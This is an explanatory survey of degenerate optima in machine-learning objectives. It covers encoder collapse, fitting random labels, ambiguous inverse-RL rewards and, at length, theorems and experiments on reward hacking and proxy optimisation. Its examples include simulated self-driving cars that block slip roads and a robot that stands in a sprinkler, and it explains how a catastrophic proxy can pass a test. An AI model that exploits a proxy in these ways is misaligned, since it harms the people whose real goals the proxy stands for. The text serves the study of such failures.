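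*Self-supervised learning* trains a network on data without labels. In a common version, an *encoder* f turns each image into a list of numbers that other programs can later use, for example to classify the image. Training minimises |f(a) − f(b)|², where a and b are two altered versions, or *views*, of the same image, such as two different crops.

An encoder that gives the same output for every image reaches the minimum loss of exactly zero, but its output contains no information about the image. Researchers call this *collapse*. It is a trivial optimum, like the constant curve that minimises Weierstrass's integral when there are no end conditions.

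The VICReg method remedies this by adding two penalties. A variance term penalises any output number that varies too little from image to image, which rules out the constant encoder. The encoder could still produce many copies of a single number, so a covariance term penalises correlations between the output numbers.

The constant encoder is then provably not a minimum over all functions, but other useless encoders are. Suppose an encoder satisfies both penalties and gives all views of an image the same output, and that no two training images share a view. Shuffling the outputs among the training images, so that a cat gets the output that belonged to a lorry, doesn't change the loss, because the two views of every image still agree and the collection of outputs is the same. The loss therefore has minimisers that assign outputs to images arbitrarily. An encoder is useful because it gives similar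 images similar outputs, and this loss doesn't require that for images outside the training set, or even for different images within it.

Another remedy, *stop-gradient*, leaves the loss unchanged and alters the training step. The algorithm treats f(b) as a fixed target and adjusts the network only through f(a). If the two views take turns as the target, this change alone doesn't help because it exactly halves the ordinary adjustment. Methods such as SimSiam therefore put a small extra network, the *predictor*, after f(a). A constant encoder with a matching constant predictor still has the lowest possible loss, so although these methods often work well in practice, their success depends on how training proceeds.

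*LeJEPA* (2025) aims to replace such devices with a loss term derived from a theorem. Among the distributions of an encoder's outputs over all images that the theorem considers, only the isotropic Gaussian, which has the same spread in every direction, minimises the worst-case error on later tasks. The method therefore adds a penalty, called SIGReg, on departures from this distribution. A collapsed encoder maps every image to the same point, which is far from an isotropic Gaussian, so the penalty excludes collapse without a stop-gradient or a second network. *LeJEPA* reports tests on more than 60 architectures with up to 1.8 billion parameters.

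The shuffling argument also applies here. Shuffling an encoder's outputs among the images doesn't change the distribution of outputs, so the theorem can determine the best distribution but not which output each image should have.

Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, dispute both the method and its target. They show that SIGReg does not reach an isotropic Gaussian in practice, and that the agreement term works against it by coupling the length of an output to its direction, which are independent in an isotropic Gaussian. Their own penalty, PolarReg, specifies the distributions of length and direction but does not require the two to be independent. On ImageNet-1k, it matched the accuracy of *LeJEPA* in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. If they are right, *LeJEPA* prevents collapse, but its success does not come from reaching the distribution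 that its theorem singles out.

### Random labels

Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that networks can learn arbitrary codes in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced the labels in standard image datasets with random ones and trained ordinary classifiers with the same settings as before. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the networks learned the random labels perfectly, but their error on new images was about 90%, the same as guessing. When only some of the labels were random, the error on new images rose towards that level as the proportion of random labels increased.

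In the experiment, networks fitted random labels with a training error close to zero, and the same networks do well on new images when the labels are real. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) shows why this rules out the standard explanation at the time, which was that a classifier works on new data because its class of functions is too limited to fit anything except a real pattern. If the class were that limited, the training error on random labels would have stayed high.

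Zhang and colleagues found that explicit penalties could improve performance on new images but were neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. Among all functions, those with the lowest classification loss include a lookup table that is right on every training image and arbitrary everywhere else. Neither the loss nor the network's capacity rules out such a table, so performance on new images must depend on the data and on how training selects a function from the class.

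Marion and Wu review what theorists have learned since. One line of work studies which solution training selects. If gradient descent, the standard training procedure, starts from a = b = 0 and has to satisfy a + b = 2, it ends at a = b = 1, although a = 100, b = −98 is also a solution. It picks the smallest solution without a penalty on size, and researchers have found related tendencies in some larger models. Others proved that a model can fit noisy training data exactly and still predict well, which they call *benign overfitting*. Experiments on *double descent* showed that the error on new data can rise as a model grows and then fall again once the model is large enough to fit all the training data. Another approach, PAC-Bayes, has produced non-trivial guarantees for some trained networks.

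Training on random labels can sometimes be useful. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) trained networks on random labels and then on fresh images, and found that the first stage could speed up later learning or harm it. The networks had learned some structure from the images themselves, but their later layers could become too specialised.

Marion and Wu stress that diffusion models have no counterpart to benign overfitting, in which a classifier labels every training image correctly and still generalises to new ones. A denoiser that exactly minimises its training loss can generate only the training images.

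### Rewards that explain any behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from behaviour, so that a machine can learn what people want from what they do. A natural loss is the gap between the reward the observed policy earns and the most any policy could earn. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal and the gap is zero. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out this solution in 2000, in one of the first papers on the subject.

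Early inverse reinforcement learning methods excluded zero reward by choosing the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Later methods usually assume that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that the probability of a course of action increases exponentially with its value. Zero reward then predicts random behaviour, which seldom fits the data. But people also make systematic mistakes. If someone keeps making the same mistake, a method that assumes only random errors will tend to infer that the person wants the result.

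*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies how to infer a person's preferences from their behaviour without assuming anything about their rationality. It represents a person by a reward and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into a policy and so contains all the person's skills and biases. A planner and reward are compatible with the evidence if the planner, given that reward, produces the observed policy.

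Any reward is compatible with the observed policy, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce that policy. Observing more behaviour does not help, since the argument already assumes that the policy is fully known. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem to show how badly a machine can do when it does not know the reward. Whatever the machine does, there is a possible reward under which its shortfall from the optimum is at least half the largest shortfall any policy could have under any reward.

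A preference for simple explanations often resolves such ambiguities. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does not work here, because the following pairs are also simple. The last column applies each pair to a chess player who tries to win but makes characteristic blunders.

| Planner | Reward | The chess player |
|---|---|---|
| Always produces the observed policy | Zero | Wants nothing and just makes these moves |
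| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each observed action, 0 for others | Wants to make exactly these moves, blunders included |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each observed action, 0 for others | Dislikes exactly these moves and makes them anyway |
| Treats any reward as its negative, then plans like a human | The negative of the human reward | Wants to lose but plans, imperfectly, to win |

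The complexity of a pair is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Any compatible pair gives the policy with one short extra instruction, which applies the planner to the reward. Another short instruction turns the policy into any of the first three pairs in the table, so none of these can be much more complex than the simplest compatible pair. The fourth pair differs from the correct one by two sign changes, so it is about as complex.

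This much is proved for programming languages with short instructions. It fails in a contrived language with a one-character name for the correct pair, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct pair is considerably more complex than the simplest ones. They support this by pointing to how detailed human biases are. For instance, an irrelevant number can influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner must specify how much of each price is bias and how much is preference, which the policy alone does not determine. People's own judgements on such questions also differ between cultures and change with the order of the questions.

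Much of the argument depends on the conjecture. Under the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit of program length halves a pair's probability. If the shortest description of human behaviour used the correct planner and reward, the first three pairs in the table would need extra instructions beyond that description. With 20 extra bits, each would be about a million times less probable than the correct pair. If the conjecture is true, the prior favours those three pairs instead. The sign-flipped pair is a problem in either case, because it is nearly the same length as the correct pair.

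Another reply is that biases may be rational given the effort of thinking or the environment in which humans evolved, so one could describe people as good planners under these conditions. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that this seems extremely difficult in practice, and that it treats evolution's goals as if they were human goals.

People do infer one another's wishes, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people share assumptions beyond simplicity about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them would let a machine infer the rest from data. One attempt they describe as promising starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. This starting point is itself a normative assumption, and it favours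 the correct pair over the sign-flipped pair because a noisily rational planner tends to pursue its reward instead of the opposite.

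## When raising a proxy reward can never lower the true reward

People rarely infer the true reward exactly from behaviour or write it down exactly. They could still optimise a proxy safely if no change of policy that raised the proxy reward lowered the true reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) found that whether such proxies exist depends on the admissible class of policies. If the agent picks from a finite list of policies, such a proxy almost always exists. If the agent can freely vary the probabilities of its actions, a proxy has this property only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same score.

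### Hackable pairs

Two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if they rank some two policies in the set in opposite orders. If J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the expected rewards of a policy π under the two rewards, this means that the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If there is no such pair, the rewards are *unhackable*. A tie does not count as a reversal, so the rewards can be unhackable even if some pairs tie on one reward and differ on the other.

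Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a household robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its reward is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans. Suppose the true reward gives each room a value of 1, written (1, 1, 1), and the proxy gives the kitchen a value of 0 instead, written (1, 1, 0).

If the robot has to choose one set of rooms, this pair is unhackable. Whenever one set has a higher proxy reward than another, the difference is at least 1. The kitchen can add at most 1 to the other set's true reward, so that set's true reward can equal the first's but not exceed it. A proxy that also leaves out the bedroom, (1, 0, 0), is hackable because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, while the true rewards are 1 and 2.

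Skalse and colleagues work through this example only for a robot that does not randomise. The figures below extend it by simple arithmetic to a robot that can randomise, and are not from their paper.

| Policy | Proxy reward (1, 1, 0) | True reward (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen for certain | 0 | 1 |
| Attic with probability 0.5, otherwise nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attic and bedroom for certain | 2 | 2 |
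| Whole house with probability 0.95, otherwise nothing | 1.9 | 2.85 |

The two rewards now rank the first two rows in opposite orders, so the pair that was unhackable is hackable, although neither reward has changed. Always cleaning the attic gives the same true reward as cleaning the kitchen. Any chance of skipping the attic makes that option's true reward lower than the kitchen's, but the proxy still ranks the attic higher.

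A proxy can also go wrong by ignoring differences between rooms. For a robot that does not randomise, valuing all rooms equally is safe if the true values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2. It is not safe if the kitchen is worth 3, because cleaning the kitchen alone is then worth more than cleaning the other two rooms, but the proxy ranks it lower.

Skalse and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that a proxy can safely leave things out if together they matter less than anything it includes. This works when the included rooms have equal values, but not in general. If the attic is worth 3, the bedroom 2 and the kitchen 1.5, the kitchen is worth less than either other room. But a proxy that leaves out the kitchen gives the attic 3 and the bedroom and kitchen together 2, while their true rewards are 3 and 3.5. Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule for this example beyond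 checking that the proxy and the true reward never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders.

### Why free choice of probabilities rules out useful proxies

The *visit count* of an action in a state is the expected number of times that a policy takes that action there. A visit t steps ahead counts as γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. A policy's expected reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of the visit count multiplied by the reward:

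J(π) = Σ F(s, a) R(s, a).

The expected reward is therefore linear in the visit counts. If an agent first tosses a coin and then follows one of two policies throughout, its visit counts and expected reward are the averages of those for the two policies.

Suppose an agent may toss such coins, two rewards are unhackable, and neither reward gives all policies the same value. Then some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. Any other policy has the same true reward as a lottery that follows the best policy with some probability α and the worst one otherwise, and the same proxy reward as a similar lottery with probability β. If α and β differed, a lottery with a probability between them would score higher than the policy on one reward and lower on the other, so the rewards would be hackable. Hence α equals β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies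 alike.

For the robot, cleaning the attic and bedroom has the same true reward as a 2/3 chance of cleaning the whole house, but the same proxy reward as cleaning the whole house for certain. A 0.95 chance of cleaning the whole house therefore has a higher true reward than cleaning the attic and bedroom but a lower proxy reward, which is why the last two rows of the table are in opposite orders.

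Most reinforcement learning uses *stationary* policies, in which the probability of each action depends only on the current state, so the agent can't base later actions on an earlier coin toss. In a corridor, a coin toss at the start could send the agent all the way left or all the way right, but under a stationary policy that gives both directions equal probability, it wanders back and forth.

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies to any set of stationary policies that contains an *open set*. A set is open if, for each policy in it, all policies with sufficiently similar action probabilities are also in it. Two unhackable rewards must then rank the policies in the larger set in the same order, unless one of the rewards is *trivial*, meaning that it gives every policy in that set the same value.

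The proof represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Expected reward is linear in these counts, so the points with equal reward form a flat surface, and the surfaces for different values of the same reward are parallel. Small changes to the action probabilities of a policy in the open set can move its point in every direction the environment allows. Two flat surfaces pass through this point, one of equal proxy reward and one of equal true reward.

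If these surfaces differ, they cross and form a wedge where the proxy reward is higher than at the point and the true reward is lower. The wedge extends up to the point, so it contains policies from the open set, and the rewards are hackable. For unhackable rewards, the surfaces must therefore coincide, and both rewards must increase towards the same side. Since each reward's surfaces are parallel, the two rewards then rank all policies the same way, even those far outside the open set.

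An open set can be very small, so many natural restrictions do not help. The set of policies whose proxy reward is within some small ε of the maximum, where a good learning algorithm should end up, contains an open set. So does the set of nearly deterministic policies, which take one action in each state with a probability of, say, at least 0.99. The last two rows of the table illustrate the first case, as both policies are within 0.1 of the maximum proxy reward of 2.

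### Finite sets of policies

On a finite set of policies, there is nearly always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor ranks all policies as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues find one by gradually changing the true reward into its opposite. Any two policies that the true reward ranks strictly must tie before their order reverses. Because there are finitely many pairs of policies, there is a first moment when some pair ties and no pair has yet reversed. The reward at that moment is the required proxy, unless it makes all the policies tie and is therefore trivial.

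*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. If they do, every reward increases, decreases or stays constant along that line, so a nontrivial proxy ranks the policies either exactly as the true reward does or in exactly the reverse order. The original theorem required only two policies with different visit counts, so it fails for a set of exactly two, because two points always lie on a line. The correction is minor, since most larger sets meet the new condition.

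The construction starts from the true reward, so it shows that a safe proxy exists but doesn't help a designer who doesn't know the true reward find one. Linearity also limits which distinctions the designer can drop. Suppose the robot's owner doesn't care about the attic as long as the other two rooms are clean. A reward that adds up a value for each room can express this only by setting the attic's value to zero, but then the attic doesn't count even when the other rooms are dirty.

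A proxy that treats some policies as equal may or may not be hackable on an infinite policy set without an open subset. Suppose the set consists of one policy A and every lottery between two others, B and C. If the true reward ranks A above B and B above C, a proxy that ranks A first and treats B and C as equal is unhackable, because every lottery between B and C is worse than A under both rewards. Skalse and colleagues also give an infinite set without an open subset on which such a proxy is hackable.

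### Errors in a model of the environment

Some agents plan with a *world model*, which predicts how the environment will respond to their actions. Such an agent can choose badly if the predictions are wrong, even with the correct reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines this failure by analogy with hackability. Two models are *exploitable* on a set of policies if they rank some pair of the policies in opposite orders under the same reward. Here, the two models of interest are the agent's model and the real environment.

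The lottery argument still works for agents that can toss a coin at the start, because a lottery's expected reward is still the average of its parts. The argument for stationary policies fails because it relies on two rewards assigning values to the same point. Two models give the same policy different visit counts, which places it at two different points.

Expected reward is also not linear in a model's probabilities. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step while it is in a certain state. It stays there with probability p at each step and can never return once it leaves. With γ = 0.9, its expected reward is 1/(1 − 0.9p). This is about 3.6 at p = 0.8, 5.3 at p = 0.9 and 10 at p = 1, so equal increases in p produce very unequal gains.

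The replacement proof uses the fact that expected reward is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. At each policy in an open set, each model has a direction in which expected reward rises fastest. If the two directions differ at some policy, some small change to the policy raises expected reward under one model and lowers it under the other. Small steps forwards and backwards along this change then give two policies whose expected rewards are in opposite orders under the two models.

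In the remaining case, the two directions agree wherever both exist in the open set. A ratio of polynomials is determined by its values in any small open region, so the directions then agree at all policies that give every action a positive probability. The paper uses this to prove that the two models rank all policies alike. On any set with an open subset, two models are therefore exploitable unless they rank all policies alike or one of them gives every policy the same value. The same proof covers errors in the reward, so the theorem of Skalse and colleagues is a special case.

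No matching guarantee holds for finite policy sets. The paper gives an example with two equally likely starting states, each with one right action, which earns 1, and one wrong action, which earns 0. The three policies are always right, always wrong, and right only in the first state. Under any model, the first policy earns the maximum, the second earns nothing, and the third falls in between. All models therefore rank the policies the same way, so no unexploitable pair has different rankings.

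This example refutes the general guarantee but does not show that exploitation is hard to avoid, because no model, however wrong, can mislead the agent in this case. More generally, if the expected rewards of the policies in a finite set all differ by at least some gap, a model whose estimates are each off by less than half that gap ranks the policies correctly. The paper leaves open which finite sets allow unexploitable models whose rankings differ.

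### The safe planning horizon

It is more useful to ask how far ahead an agent can plan before two models seriously disagree. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two models *ε-exploitable* if some policy is better than another by more than ε under one model and worse by more than ε under the other. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. The error δ is the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for any set of next states, given the same state and action. The effective planning horizon is h = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

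The paper relies on a bound by Lobel and Parr (2024), which says that the two models' estimates of any policy's expected reward differ by at most

B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

If a pair of policies differs by more than ε in one direction under one model and by more than ε in the other direction under the other, adding the two differences gives more than 2ε. But the sum can't exceed 2B, because each policy contributes at most B. So if B is at most ε, the models are not ε-exploitable. Solving B = ε for h gives the safe horizon:

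H(ε, δ) = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With δ = 0.01 and a tolerance of ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing δ to 0.0001 extends it to 101 steps, so a model has to be a hundred times more accurate for an agent to plan about ten times further ahead. As a rougher rule, any horizon below √(ε/δ) is safe.

Beyond the safe horizon, small errors in the model can have large effects. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it falls into a state where it earns nothing and can't escape. One action is perfectly safe and the other leads to a fall with probability 0.01, but the model swaps the two. Over a horizon of 100, always taking the safe action is worth 100 and always taking the risky one about 50. The model's transition probabilities are off by at most one percentage point, yet an agent that trusts the model takes the risky action and loses about half its reward. The paper uses this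 example to show that for every horizon beyond the safe one, some model with the same δ is unsafe.

The guarantee rules out only reversals larger than ε under both models. A policy that looks slightly better in the agent's model can be worse in reality by more than ε, although the bound keeps this loss below 2ε.

### How strict the definition is

Two rewards are hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, however small the loss of true reward and however unlikely training is to produce those policies. Suppose the robot's true reward is (1, 1, 1) and the proxy is (1, 1, 0.999). Cleaning the attic with probability 0.9995 has a higher proxy reward than cleaning the kitchen for certain, 0.9995 against 0.999, but its true reward is 0.0005 lower. The rewards are therefore hackable, although every policy's proxy reward is within 0.001 of its true reward. Hackability doesn't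 measure how much true reward an agent can lose by maximising a proxy.

An unhackable proxy can still be useless. A proxy that is zero everywhere is unhackable with every true reward because it never ranks one policy above another. But every policy maximises it, including the worst. If the robot does not randomise, even the useful proxy (1, 1, 0) gives it no reason to clean the kitchen.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict", mainly because it is symmetric. A policy with low proxy reward and high true reward makes a pair hackable, just as the reverse does, but training on the proxy is unlikely to find it. They note that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Simple policies of this kind are more worrying because training may pass through them early. The designer then sees good results and comes to trust the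 proxy, before further optimisation lowers the true reward.

They suggest counting a reversal only if the true rewards differ by more than some threshold, or weighting it by the chance that training reaches the policies involved. They also stress that a hackable reward does not always lead to hacking. They cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in which optimising deliberately imperfect proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

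Skalse and colleagues nevertheless conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and "so cannot be safely optimized". They also argue that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable when the true reward reflects broad human values. The theorem supports the claims about hackability, at least for finite environments and sufficiently rich policy sets. But as their caveats imply, the claim about safety needs evidence about which policies training reaches and how bad they are.

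### A definition based on correlation

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking relative to a base policy. They argue that designers pick a proxy because it tracks the true reward for the behaviour they have in mind. The negative of the true reward, for example, is not a reasonable proxy, so they would not call the result of optimising it reward hacking.

They therefore require the proxy and true rewards to have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that the base policy visits, weighted by its visit counts. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if this happens with at least one policy that maximises it.

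In one traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When cars drive as people normally do, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so the two rewards are correlated. But the self-driving cars can also raise the average speed by blocking the slip roads, which keeps traffic on the motorway flowing freely while the cars behind the blockade never arrive.

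Laidlaw and colleagues checked the definition in five simulated environments. In each, the proxy and true rewards were correlated under a natural base policy, and training on the proxy alone lowered the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs.

| Environment | Proxy's main flaw | Base policy | Trained on the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Measures average speed | −2,280 | −57,380 |
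| Pandemic policy | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of insulin first | −72,600 | −599,000 |
| Chatbot | Smaller, less reliable model of human preferences | 16.37 | 9.16 |
| Watering tomatoes | Also rewards standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 |

The scales differ between environments, and the chatbot's "true" reward is a larger learned model. Earlier researchers had used several of these environments as examples of reward hacking, so the results show that the definition covers recognised cases. They don't show how often correlated proxies fail.

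In the cleaning robot example, whether the proxy is hackable depends on the base policy. Neither paper makes this calculation, but one can treat each set of rooms as a single action and compare the proxy (1, 1, 0) with the true reward (1, 1, 1). If the base policy cleans each room independently with probability 0.5, the correlation is about 0.82 and the base policy's true reward is 1.5. Every policy that maximises the proxy cleans the attic and bedroom and so earns a true reward of at least 2, so the proxy is not hackable. If the base policy cleans each room with probability 0.9, the correlation is the same but the base policy's true reward is 2.7. A robot that maximises the proxy and skips the kitchen earns only 2, so the proxy is now hackable.

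The correlation does not limit how far the proxy and true rewards can diverge where the base policy never goes. Laidlaw and colleagues count this as an advantage, because real proxies fail badly in unfamiliar situations. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) points out that these are the regions an agent might exploit under intensive optimisation. A high correlation therefore does not ensure safety by itself, although Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for policies whose visit counts stay close enough to those of the base policy.

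Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, apply both definitions to a method that corrects a proxy step by step. At each step, the method trains a policy on the current reward and collects preferences between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's. It then adjusts the reward to fit the preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove, under strong assumptions including error-free preferences, that once the best policy for the corrected reward stops changing, that policy earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. The corrected reward is then not hackable under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, with the reference policy as the base policy.

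The corrected reward is also unhackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, but only on the set of those two policies. The proof does not cover how it ranks any others. In the insulin simulation, training on the corrected reward eventually made the results worse when it ran for longer than in the method itself.

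## How bad the maximum of a proxy can be

A proxy is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, but a hackable proxy can still do its user almost no harm. The danger depends on how much true reward remains once an agent has maximised the proxy. That depends on what the proxy gets wrong, how far the quantities it leaves out can fall, and how hard the agent optimises.

### An attribute the proxy omits

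Suppose a school divides ten hours a week into x hours for tested subjects and y hours for everything else. The true utility is ln x + ln y, so each extra hour of either kind is worth less than the one before. The school's funders look only at ln x.

| x | y | Proxy, ln x | True utility, ln x + ln y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 7 | 3 | 1.95 | 3.04 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
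| 9.999 | 0.001 | 2.30 | −4.61 |

True utility peaks at an equal split. Going from 9 hours to 9.999 raises the proxy by only 0.105 and lowers true utility by 6.8. If y can be any positive number, the proxy approaches ln 10 without reaching it as y approaches zero, while true utility falls without limit.

A rule that y must be at least 1 stops the fall in true utility, because the school then does best on the proxy at x = 9, where true utility is 2.20. But whoever writes the rule has to know that y matters and roughly how much of it is enough, since a floor of 0.001 still allows true utility to fall to −4.61. Writing the rule takes less knowledge than writing a correct proxy, because the rule's author doesn't need to know how much x is worth giving up for more y.

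In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) prove a general result of this kind. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the designer values. They assume the following:

- True utility U is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute.
- A state s is feasible if its cost satisfies C(s) ≤ 0 and each attribute i is at least its lower bound bᵢ. The cost C is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute.
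- The proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in the J attributes it counts, where J is less than L, and ignores the others.
- The agent moves only through feasible states and eventually brings the proxy as close as one likes to its highest feasible value, or raises it without limit if there is none.

If the agent's path converges, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lower bound. If one were still above its bound, the agent could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy counts.

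This result need not be bad, since the lower bounds may be harmless. The main theorem therefore covers the case where they are low. It uses the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u, ignoring the lower bounds. This set is compact for every u if and only if, for every u, every proxy of the kind described and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that maximising the proxy brings true utility to u or lower whenever bₖ < B. For lists of numbers, compact means closed and bounded, so a large enough change in any direction gives a state that either violates C(s) ≤ 0 or has true utility below u.

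The school fits the theorem if we measure its attributes as a = ln x and b = ln y, which can be any real numbers. True utility is a + b, and the cost is eᵃ + eᵇ − 10. Neither attribute can exceed ln 10, so if a + b is at least u, neither can be below u − ln 10. The set of feasible points with utility at least u is therefore compact. For u = 0, the theorem's B can be −ln 10, which corresponds to y = 0.1. If the floor on y is below 0.1, the maximum of the proxy has negative true utility.

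Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also simulate a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. True utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. When the recommender optimises a proxy based on the first two, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting value. The same happens with every other pair. If no attribute can go below zero, the eventual loss is moderate, because maximising the sum of two attributes gives a true utility of 14.1, compared with a possible 20.

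### Conditions that do not need a bottomless fall

Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition. It is too weak because it implies harm only if some lower bound is low enough. Suppose the school must keep y at 1 or more and starts at x = 0.5, where true utility is 1.56. Maximising the proxy then raises true utility to 2.20, even though the compactness condition holds.

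The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lowest possible level. If we replace ln x + ln y with the product xy, the school's options keep the same ranking, but true utility can't go below zero. For any u below zero, the set in the theorem contains every affordable state, however low its attributes, so it is not compact. Yet maximising x takes the product from 25 at the equal split to 0.01 at x = 9.999.

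Neth proposes two replacement conditions. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound. Maximising the proxy then misses the true optimum, because it pushes every omitted attribute to its lower bound. *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted attribute is above its lower bound in the current state, and that the current state is better than any feasible state in which that attribute is at its lower bound. Maximising the proxy then leaves the designer worse off than doing nothing.

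With a floor of y = 1, Actual Balance holds if the school starts at x = 2, where true utility is 2.77, but not if it starts at x = 0.5. The condition depends only on how true utility ranks states, so the result is the same for ln x + ln y as for xy.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, because it requires that losing the omitted attribute would outweigh any gain elsewhere. Its merit is that people can debate whether this holds in a particular case without first settling on a numerical utility function. Neth defends it by arguing that the world is at present at least somewhat balanced, a claim that is more plausible for some omitted attributes than for others. The result also concerns only the end of the process and gives no estimate of how soon the harm begins.

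### Every attribute counted, with the wrong weights

A proxy can include everything that matters and still fail if it gives something too little weight. If the school's funders maximised ln x + w ln y, they would get x = 10/(1 + w). With w = 0.0001, the school would spend 9.999 hours on tested subjects and the true utility would be −4.61, as if the funders had left y out.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that increase with every attribute people value but may trade those attributes off differently from true utility. If the feasible attribute values are bounded, maximising some proxy of this kind is guaranteed to bring true utility to η or lower if and only if true utility is at most η somewhere on the *Pareto frontier*. The frontier is the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling.

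If the school must give at least one hour to each kind of subject, the worst points on its frontier are the splits of 9 hours and 1 hour, so maximising a proxy that increases in both cannot bring true utility below 2.20. A proxy that increases in every attribute does at least prevent waste, because the agent ends on the frontier. Cross and colleagues note that such a proxy can lead to the worst feasible state only if the feasible set has an unusual shape.

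### Proxies that pass a strict test

Designers could instead compare the proxy's values directly with human ones and deploy the agent only if the two agree closely enough. Cross and colleagues examine how strict such a test must be. They call a proxy *catastrophic* if unlimited optimisation drives expected human value to its lowest possible level for every optimisation method and every initial distribution that covers the whole state space. The definition requires that, as optimising power k grows, the method concentrates all probability on states whose proxy value is close to the maximum. The Boltzmann optimiser, for example, multiplies each state's initial probability by exp(k × proxy value) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

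In the finite test, human and proxy values both lie between 0 and 1 and may differ on at most a fraction β of all states. If humans give no state a value of 1 and don't value all states equally, a catastrophic proxy can pass whenever β allows at least one error, because it only has to give the worst state a value of 1.

Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a railway junction that has two switches and four possible settings. Humans value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. The proxy has the same values for the first three settings but assigns 1 to the collision. If all four settings start out equally likely, expected human value under the Boltzmann optimiser falls from 0.5 at k = 0 to 0.26 at k = 10 and 0.006 at k = 50. A junction with 30 switches has over a billion settings, and a test must rule out an error in any of them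 to rule out a catastrophic proxy.

If people give some states a perfect 1, the test can be looser. If human values take at least three levels, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about every perfect state and one other state. This is partly because the definition is strict. If the proxy gives 1 to both a perfect state and the collision, some optimisers will choose the collision but others won't, so the proxy is not catastrophic.

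In the continuous test, a state is a point in an n-dimensional box. The human and proxy value functions are continuous, each with minimum 0 and maximum 1. To pass, the proxy must differ from the human value by more than a tolerance α with probability less than β when states are drawn from some probability density. For every human value function and all positive α and β, a catastrophic proxy can pass this test.

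The proof adds a thin spike to the proxy at the state people like least. If the spike covers a billionth of the sampling probability, a million random samples have a 99.9% chance of missing it entirely. Like Courant's spikes, it completely changes the maximum while barely affecting an average.

Capping the proxy's slope would restrict the class and make the spike wider, but this helps much less when states have many dimensions. In one dimension, if human value is f(x) = x and the proxy's slope is at most 10, a proxy that equals 1 at x = 0 must differ noticeably from f on about 9% of the interval, so a moderately strict test would detect it. In ten dimensions, the same cap allows a spike that occupies less than one ten-billionth of the box.

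### The information a safe objective must carry

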